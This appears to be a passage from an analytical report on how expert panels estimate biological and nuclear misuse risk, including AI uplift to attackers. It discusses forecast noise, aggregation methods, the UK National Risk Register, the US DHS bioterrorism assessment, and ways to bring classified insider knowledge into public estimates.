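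Long surveys make it even harder to be consistent. One of Righetti's reviewers wrote, "I lose track of what I think as I work through". In the nuclear survey, 50 of the 151 participants gave at least one forecast that contradicted their other answers or their written reasons. For example, it is contradictory to say that the risk would fall whether or not an event happened.

The same survey asked about events before 2030, and the two groups came much closer to each other on the likelier ones:

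| Event before 2030 | Median expert | Median superforecaster | Expert figure divided by superforecaster figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 30% | 0.8 |
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 19% | 1.3 |
| A state other than Iran acquires them | 1% | 5% | 0.2 |
| Someone deliberately uses a nuclear weapon | 1% | 0.5% | 2 |
| A non-state group acquires one | 1% | 0.3% | 3 |
| A state launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack | 1.3% | 0.1% | 13 |
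| A weapon explodes by accident | 1% | 0.05% | 20 |

Four of the last five expert medians are exactly 1%, although they are for very different events. Some experts may have used 1% as a round number for "unlikely", much as people use 50% for "no idea". The middle half of the experts' answers on an accidental explosion ran from 0.01% to 10%, a factor of 1,000.

### Bias, information and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to separate some of these causes. It illustrates this with a researcher who tosses a fair coin twice and asks for the chance of two heads.

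The chance that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads is 25%. A forecaster who has seen the first toss should instead say 50% if it was heads and 0% if it was tails. Their answers vary from round to round because they have information about the outcome. A forecaster who has seen neither toss but wrongly believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%. This error is bias because it pushes the estimate in a predictable direction. A third forecaster looks at an unrelated coin by mistake. They also say 50% or 0%, but this variation is noise because it has no connection with the outcome.

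In any single round, the person who saw the right coin and the person who saw the wrong one may both say 50%. Similarly, a former official's high estimate of the attempt rate could come from a revealing file or a bad guess.

The full model gives each event a hidden score, Z\*, which adds up all the evidence for and against it. The event happens if the score is above zero. Each forecaster has an imperfect reading of that score, Z, and the model defines three quantities:

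- Bias is the average of Z minus the average of Z\*.
- Information is the covariance of Z and Z\*, which measures how closely the forecaster's reading follows the true score.
- Noise is the variance of Z minus the information, or the part of the variation that doesn't follow the true score.

The forecaster then states the probability

Φ(Z / √(1 − information))

where Φ is the function that turns a score on the standard bell curve into a probability between 0 and 1.

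This formula shows why noise matters so much for rare events. When Satopää and colleagues simulated untrained forecasters, they set information at 0.2 and noise at 1, based on estimates from the IARPA tournament. Suppose everyone on a panel has the same evidence and would say 50% without noise. Noise of that size would spread the middle half of their answers from about 23% to 77%. If they would all say 0.3% without noise, the middle half would run from about 0.023% to 2.3%, a factor of 100.

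Ordinary noise could therefore produce a spread half as wide as the one in the outbreak survey, even if everyone on the panel had the same information. This is only an illustration, because the noise value comes from political questions on which change happened about a fifth of the time, and nobody has measured it for epidemics. Skilled forecasters are also less noisy than untrained ones.

Satopää and colleagues say that separating bias from noise in forecasts of a single event is difficult and arguably impossible. Their comparisons used between 87 and 191 questions with known outcomes, whereas a misuse panel has one main question, about an event that may never happen. Its organisers could at least ask the same people the same question again a few weeks later. If many answers changed tenfold without any news, noise would be a likely explanation.

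In the tournament, training, teamwork and grouping the best forecasters together improved accuracy mainly by reducing noise. This was true even of the training meant to correct biases. A companion paper, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021), found that simple averaging also works almost entirely by reducing noise. But averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. If all the members of a panel start from the same incomplete list of public plots, their estimates may agree closely and all be far too low.

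### Signs of secret evidence

Suppose an organiser knows which panel members once had classified access. If those members learned something important about hidden plots, they should tend to agree with one another. They should also differ from the other members on the attempt rate, but not on how many novices would succeed in a laboratory. Open debate shouldn't change their estimates much, because the others can't rebut evidence they haven't heard.

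The contrast between the two parameters is the most useful of these signs. Someone who is generally pessimistic or tends to give high numbers would probably raise both. Someone who has read case files on would-be attackers has a specific reason to raise only the attempt rate, or to lower it if the files were reassuring.

People whose estimates rely on secret evidence should also know that those estimates are unusual. In the nuclear survey, participants also predicted the median expert's forecast. The third of experts who predicted it least accurately had a median of 25% for their own forecasts, compared with 2% for the most accurate third. Many people with very high estimates seem not to have realised how far they were from their colleagues, as they probably would have if they were using evidence they knew the others lacked.

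Agreement among former officials would not prove that their views rest on classified evidence. They may agree because they had the same training, or because they spent their careers in agencies where missing an attack was the worst possible mistake. Holding firm in a debate would not prove it either, since people can do that without secret information. Disagreement would not rule it out, because two officials who worked in different compartments might disagree even though both had seen good evidence.

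None of the misuse panels discussed earlier broke down its answers by clearance. The nearest published comparison seems to be in the nuclear study, where experts affiliated with governments tended to give lower probabilities of a catastrophe and those at advocacy organisations tended to give higher ones. The groups were small and the differences weren't statistically significant. Affiliation is also a poor proxy for access, because many government employees have no clearance. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that insiders are more worried than outsiders.

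### Background doesn't show who is right

*Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015) reports a Delphi survey of 59 experts. It argues that judging the security risks of biological research requires first estimating how likely biological weapons are to threaten national security. Biologists saw less risk than the other participants, and participants over 50 saw more than younger ones.

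The survey can't show which of these groups is closest to the truth, because it compares people's opinions with each other and not with the true risk. There are plausible reasons to trust each group. Biologists know how often experiments fail, and security specialists know more about the people who might attempt an attack. Older participants remember the weapons programmes of the Cold War, while younger ones may have a better grasp of current technology. The age difference also may not generalise, since neither age nor years of experience made a significant difference to experts' forecasts of a catastrophe in the nuclear survey.

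Participants in the XPT, who included 89 superforecasters and 14 specialists in biological risk, had months to argue. In the survey after the tournament, the median specialist put the chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.01%. The gap had grown since the start because the superforecasters had lowered their estimate about tenfold, while the specialists had raised theirs slightly.

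These questions weren't part of the discussions, and only seven of the 14 specialists answered the final survey, so the result doesn't quite show that debate failed. The specialists' median may have risen because the more worried ones stayed.

The specialists were more worried than the superforecasters about some biological risks but not others. For a natural pathogen killing at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were almost equal, at 0.85% for the specialists and 1% for the superforecasters. The specialists expected more biological attacks with over 1,000 deaths by 2050 (3.4, against 2). But for attacks with over 100,000 deaths, their medians were zero, while the superforecasters expected 0.15 by states and 0.038 by other groups.

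Expecting no such attacks by 2050 seems hard to reconcile with putting extinction at 1%. The XPT's organisers suggest that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their answers about particular causes. The specialists may also have been thinking of causes the survey left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on its own.

The Forecasting Research Institute later scored the tournament questions that had come due by 2025 and found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Accuracy on those questions also had no clear relationship with how much long-term risk a person saw. These results therefore give no good reason to prefer either the 0.01% or the 1% estimate.

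### Median, mean and geometric mean

Organisers usually combine the answers into one number, and their choice of method can change the result severalfold. If three forecasters say 0.005%, 0.3% and 1%, the median (the middle answer) is 0.3%, the mean (the sum divided by three) is 0.435%, and the geometric mean (the cube root of the three answers multiplied together) is about 0.114%.

| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean |
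|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005%, 0.3%, 1% | 0.3% | 0.44% | 0.11% |
| The lowest falls to 0.0005% | 0.3% | 0.43% | 0.05% |
| The highest rises to 10% | 0.3% | 3.4% | 0.25% |

A company that had promised to add safeguards if the risk exceeded 0.2% would have to add them if it used the median or mean of the original three answers, but not if it used their geometric mean.

Each method suits a different explanation for the disagreement. If each of the three is equally likely to have the right figure, the arithmetic mean is the correct probability to act on. The geometric mean makes more sense if everyone has the same evidence and their errors are random and multiplicative, so that an estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. However, it is very sensitive to tiny estimates, and a single estimate of zero makes the result zero. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) makes the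 general point that different assumptions about why forecasts vary lead to different ways of combining them.

The nuclear study reports medians because they are simple, transparent and hard for a few extreme answers to distort. In the institute's earlier work, the median was also never the highest or lowest of the methods compared. These are sensible reasons, but resistance to extreme answers can also hide a well-informed minority. A median is also misleading when answers form two clusters. It may fall between them, at a number nobody believes, or jump from one cluster to the other when a single person changes their answer.

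Organisers should choose how to combine the estimates before they see them. Otherwise, someone could pick the geometric mean to make the risk look lower or the arithmetic mean to make it look higher.

### Learning or conformity?

Three months later, Parry and colleagues showed the forecasters the trial results and each other's forecasts, then asked the outbreak question again. The forecasters' answers moved closer together. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

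People may have changed their answers because they learned from the trial, in which AI helped less than most of them had expected. They may also have moved towards the group because they felt uncomfortable being far from it. They saw both the trial's result and the group's answers before answering again, so the survey can't separate the two effects.

Some details suggest that the trial may not be the whole explanation. The 15 people who had predicted the results best should have had the least to learn from them, yet six of them (40%) lowered their outbreak estimate, the same share as in the whole group. The sample is tiny, though, and even these forecasters may have been somewhat surprised. A disappointing result for AI also doesn't easily explain why nine people raised their estimates, unless they had expected even fewer novices to succeed.

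If two forecasters differed mainly on the attempt rate, the trial gave them no reason to converge. Some of the narrowing may also have happened without anyone changing their mind, if the 12 people who didn't return had unusually high or low estimates.

A forecaster who moves towards the group isn't always making a mistake, since other people's forecasts are evidence too. The move is more worrying when that forecaster is the only one with relevant information. Organisers could learn more by collecting one set of answers after showing the trial results and another after showing the group's forecasts.

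### What to show the people who use the estimate

Johns Hopkins APL (2024) quotes a cost-benefit analysis that tried to use Lugar's survey. According to that analysis, 62% of respondents put the ten-year risk of a nuclear attack between 10% and 50%, and the top of this range would justify five times as much defensive spending as the bottom. A single average hides this range from the official who has to decide how much to spend.

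People who use a misuse estimate should see every panel member's answer, without names, on a logarithmic scale, because forecasts of 0.005% and 1% would look almost identical on an ordinary scale from 0% to 100%. They should also see the main reasons for the high and low answers, including which past cases members started from and how they understood the question. If the answers form two clusters, these reasons may show whether members disagree about the risk itself or only interpreted the question differently.

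The estimates for each parameter also matter, because forecasters can agree on the overall estimate for incompatible reasons. One may think that many people try and almost all fail, while another thinks that hardly anyone tries but most would succeed. Both could estimate 0.3%, but the first should worry far more about a model that helps novices in the laboratory.

Righetti's panel shows that a total risk estimate can conceal disagreement about its components. In his AI scenario, the experts' median estimate of the number of capable people was about a third of his. If they had agreed with him about everything else, their estimate of epidemic risk would also have been about a third of his, or 0.37% a year, but their median was 0.6%. As far as separate medians can show, this suggests that the experts expected fewer capable people but were more pessimistic about what those people would do, or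 about how often a release would become an epidemic.

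## What would let more of what insiders know reach the public estimate?

The most direct approach is to have people with current classified access make the estimate and to publish only their answer. The British government already does this by keeping a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishing an external version, the National Risk Register, for emergency planners and businesses.

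### A closed assessment with a public result

For the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), officials score a deliberate attack by assessing the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of the targets. They combine the three into one probability that a "reasonable worst-case scenario" happens within two years. The public sees that probability as one of five bands, each covering risks about five times as likely as the band below.

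Those bands are fine enough to be useful. The table converts some earlier estimates into two-year probabilities. Those estimates are worldwide, while the register covers harm to Britain, so the table only tests the scale.

| Estimate | Chance in one year | Chance in two years | Register's band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's baseline | 0.15% | 0.3% | 0.2–1% |
| Righetti's AI scenario | 1.05% | 2.1% | 1–5% |
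| Median expert in the 2025 survey, baseline | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.2–1% |
| The same, if AI matched the virologists | 1.5% | 3.0% | 1–5% |
| Righetti's baseline with 30 times as many attempts | 4.7% | 9.2% | 5–25% |

The register's bands would show the effect of AI in both studies, but the standard vocabulary of British intelligence analysts would not, because it uses "remote chance" for every probability up to 5%.

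The register obscures the risks that a misuse panel cares about, because officials group the most sensitive ones and publish the average of their scores. The Cabinet Office's *Smaller scale CBRN attacks*, an entry from an earlier edition, describes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios together, so readers can't get a separate figure for biological attacks.

Averaging the scores can also mislead. Suppose one scenario has a 0.5% chance (score 2) and another a 10% chance (score 4). The average score is 3, which means 1–5%. Neither scenario is in that band, and the chance that at least one of them happens is over 10%. And when the combined likelihood score for conventional attacks on infrastructure fell from 4 to 3 in 2025, readers couldn't tell whether one scenario had become much less likely or several had become slightly less likely.

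An AI company would also need to know how much AI adds to the published likelihoods. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the officials responsible for each risk must now show how long-term trends, including AI, make it worse. The likelihoods may therefore already include some effect of AI. The government could help by publishing a biological risk score with and without that effect.

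### The American bioterrorism assessment

The US Department of Homeland Security revealed much less about its 2006 assessment, which ranked 28 biological agents by expected deaths. The department classified the results, and a committee of outside scientists that reviewed the work complained in the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* that nobody could reproduce them. The department had divided every result by a constant to make the average risks add up to one, but left the constant out of its report. Someone with access could see that one agent was three times as risky as another, but not whether either would kill ten people a year or ten thousand. The committee pointed out that if better detection and quarantine cut the expected deaths from every agent to a third, none of the reported figures would change.

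A closed process doesn't guarantee that the estimates draw on secret knowledge, either. Most of the experts who supplied probabilities in 2006 worked for Battelle, a research contractor. In other work for the department, intelligence analysts did estimate terrorists' choices and chances of success, according to *Intelligence and Risk Analysis*, a project summary from CREATE, a research centre at the University of Southern California.

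The committee also objected to how the assessment treated attackers. Experts had to say in advance how likely terrorists were to make each choice, and those probabilities stayed fixed whatever the government did. That makes sense for earthquakes, but terrorists can watch which defences go up and change their plans. The committee recommended deriving the probabilities from models in which terrorists observe American defences and choose the option that best serves their goals.

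That approach is deliberately cautious, and it is too cautious if most armed groups stick to familiar methods, as Bajema and Zarka's experts thought. Still, a fixed probability is a particularly bad choice for estimating AI misuse risk, because the question is what people will do when an attack becomes easier.

### Asking only about attempts

An organiser could ask insiders to estimate only the attempt rate, where secret records probably help most, and use open evidence for everything else. To allow for attackers who adapt, the organiser could ask for the rate if a science graduate who tried had a 1% chance of making the virus, as in Righetti's baseline, and the rate if the chance were 11%, as in his AI scenario. His own answer was that the rate would double.

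This would take an official perhaps an hour, and a review board would have only two numbers to check. But the numbers have to fit the rest of the model. Suppose the public record suggests one attempt, with a 26% chance of getting past the authorities. An insider knows of nine more, all of which the authorities stopped, and raises the attempt rate tenfold. If the open panel keeps the 26%, it will expect 2.6 attempts to get through instead of 0.26, even though none of the extra nine did. It would be safer to ask the insider for the rate of attempts that the authorities would fail to stop.

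The final estimate can also reveal the insider's number, because anyone can divide the estimate by the other parameters if those are public. The *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015), a US government working draft, avoids the equivalent problem by withholding more. It includes some estimates of the harm from a terrorist attack, but it defines risk as harm multiplied by frequency. Because the frequencies are classified, the comparisons of risk are classified too.

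As a compromise, the organiser could publish a range. If insiders thought attempts were 30 times as common as Righetti assumes, the two-year risk would be 9.2%, and the organiser could publish "5–25%". A reader who worked backwards using the public parameters would learn only that the insiders' multiplier was between about 16 and 89. An AI company could then see that the public estimate was far too low without learning any actual count of plots.

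According to CREATE's account, some analysts felt that risk researchers could do better than use them as a source of probabilities. CREATE's project aimed to have the two groups work together instead. On a misuse panel, an official could help write the questions, and might notice that "attempt" means something different in case files than in the risk model.

### The same questions for two panels

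An organiser could also put identical questions to a panel with clearances and a panel without, and publish the difference between their forecasts. The closest existing comparison is between the Good Judgment Project and the intelligence agencies' own prediction market, but it used ordinary geopolitical questions, and the two sides combined their forecasts in different ways. INFER, RAND's public forecasting platform for government users, could supply the uncleared panel, but the organiser would still have to recruit the cleared one and get permission to publish.

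If the two panels were made up of different people, it would be hard to tell whether a difference between their estimates came from classified information or from who happened to be recruited. Suppose an organiser drew two panels of 20 people at random from a population that disagreed as much as the forecasters in the outbreak survey, and gave both panels the same evidence. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the panels' geometric means would still differ by a factor of five or more about one time in five.

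Asking the same cleared people before and after a classified briefing would remove most of that noise. It would also show what the insiders initially believed, which an open panel needs to know to judge how far to move its own estimate. A control group that answered twice without a briefing would show how much people's answers change without one.

Officials might refuse to publish a large gap because it would reveal that they knew something alarming. But if they published only small gaps, people could infer nearly as much from their silence. To avoid this, officials would have to agree on the form of the announcement before seeing the answers, for example "lower", "about the same" or "at least three times higher", and commit to publishing the result whatever it was, which few agencies would be comfortable doing.

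### Judges who give a verdict

In Righetti's scenario for the discovery of dangerous viruses, judges appointed by the US national security community decide whether an AI system has crossed a defined threshold. They can review dangerous results that no public panel should see and announce only yes or no. The public panel can say in advance how much each answer would change its risk estimate.

This suits how AI companies make decisions, since many of their commitments depend on thresholds. Righetti calculates that if AI gave the laboratory and planning help described in his main scenario, the extra deaths would amount to about $100 billion of harm a year, which meets OpenAI's definition of "severe harm".

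A verdict can be wrong, though. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis* (2024), on nuclear war and nuclear terrorism, says that analysts should allow for both false alarms and missed warnings when they update on new information. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its model has crossed Righetti's main threshold. The judges say yes to 90% of models that have crossed it and to 20% of those that haven't. After a yes, the chance that the model has crossed it is

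(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.20) ≈ 66%

and the company's estimate of the yearly epidemic risk should be about 0.74%, somewhat below the 1.05% for a model that has certainly crossed. To do this calculation, the company needs the judges' error rates. An organiser could estimate them by slipping in a few models whose abilities other tests had already settled.

The judges' verdict also covers only capability. They may have a view on how many people would misuse the model, but a yes-or-no answer on a laboratory threshold doesn't convey it.

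### Weighing members when the main question never resolves

In all of these designs, someone has to decide how much each group member's answer counts. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a method that scores experts on test questions whose answers the organiser knows, or soon will. For each question, the expert gives three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

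Over 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would expect one true answer below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value. The calibration score is roughly the probability that such an expert would deviate from this pattern by at least as much as the expert being scored did.

| True answers in each interval, out of 20 | Answers outside the expert's range | Calibration score |
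|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 4 | 0.62 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 8 | 0.006 |

Cooke multiplies this calibration score by a second score, which rewards narrow ranges, and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a cutoff. An expert can't gain much by giving narrow ranges, because the second score usually varies far less than the first.

The method gives overconfident people little weight, and many officials are overconfident, if Friedman's survey is any guide. A former official whose ranges missed eight times in 20 would have about a hundredth of the weight of someone who missed four times, before accounting for how narrow their ranges were. That would be a problem if the official was the only member who had read a file on a foiled plot. The weights depend heavily on the choice of test questions. Questions about laboratory trials would favour biologists and good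 generalists. An organiser with clearance could instead test who understands the hidden cases by asking about old, closed investigations, such as how many of a certain year's alarming reports turned out to be real.

Reciprocal scoring can score forecasts without known answers. Ezra Karger and three co-authors proposed it in 2021 for questions that nobody can resolve in time. The organiser sets up two skilled groups and rewards each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If people expect the other group to work hard and reason well, their best guess at its median should be their own best guess at the truth.

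That doesn't work for someone with secret information. Suppose an official has seen evidence that justifies 5% and is sure that nobody in the other group has seen it. The official expects that group to say 0.3%, so answering 0.3% earns the reward. An honest 5% would score as a bad error, so the scheme rewards the official for leaving out the knowledge the organisers recruited them for.

Scoring people on how well they predict another group's estimate could work if both groups had the same classified briefing, because each member would expect the others to take the evidence into account. With only one insider, the organiser would do better to ask for both the official's own estimate and a prediction of the other group's, and score only the prediction. A gap between the two would show that the official knew they disagreed with everyone else, but the scoring wouldn't show whether they had good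 reason to.

### Who checks a closed panel?

Outsiders can't audit a number from a closed panel because they can't see the evidence, and they may not know who the members were or whether someone made an arithmetic mistake. This is the most serious objection to giving insiders more influence, and the American assessment shows that the problem occurs in practice.

One of its formulas was meant to give the average number of attacks a group would carry out before the authorities stopped it. In the committee's illustration, each further attack has a 90% chance of success and the correct average is ten, but the department's formula gave 1.25. After the committee objected, the department's contractor offered a new formula, which gave 91. The assessment multiplied expected deaths by this average, so either error could have changed the results by a factor of about eight or nine, and a reader who saw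 only the final ranking could not have found it.

Publishing the method would let outsiders catch errors of that kind. Britain publishes a general description of its method, but not the calculation behind each score. The *Strategic National Risk Assessment* describes its classified terrorism calculations only in enough detail for a reviewer with the right clearances to repeat them. Organisers should also publish how they chose the experts, which Lugar's survey never properly explained. Booker and colleagues had to ask a former member of his staff, who said the survey was a kind of "hearing" for "elites" whom Lugar and his team knew. Publishing the method would not reveal bad evidence, however, because a correct formula gives a wrong answer if the attempt rate is wrong.

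A published track record would help. An agency could record every forecast its panel makes, score them when it learns the outcomes, and publish the scores without the questions. Mandel and Barnes's study of Canadian analysts shows that a government can allow something similar. The agency may also learn whether a suspected plot was real when the public never does, so a closed panel could build a record on hidden plots, which no open panel can. But the agency would be scoring its own panel, and it would know much less about the plots it had missed.

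The remaining option is outside reviewers with clearances. For its 2024 study of nuclear risk, the National Academies' committee collected information in classified meetings over seven months and then published an abbreviated public report. British ministers have also brought in outside experts to examine the classified assessments behind the register. These reviewers can say publicly whether the classified evidence supports the estimate without revealing that evidence.

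Reviewers can only review what the agency gives them, though. The 2008 committee could read the department's report but still didn't know the missing constant. Reviewers should therefore have the right to publish a list of what they asked for and didn't get, in general terms if necessary.
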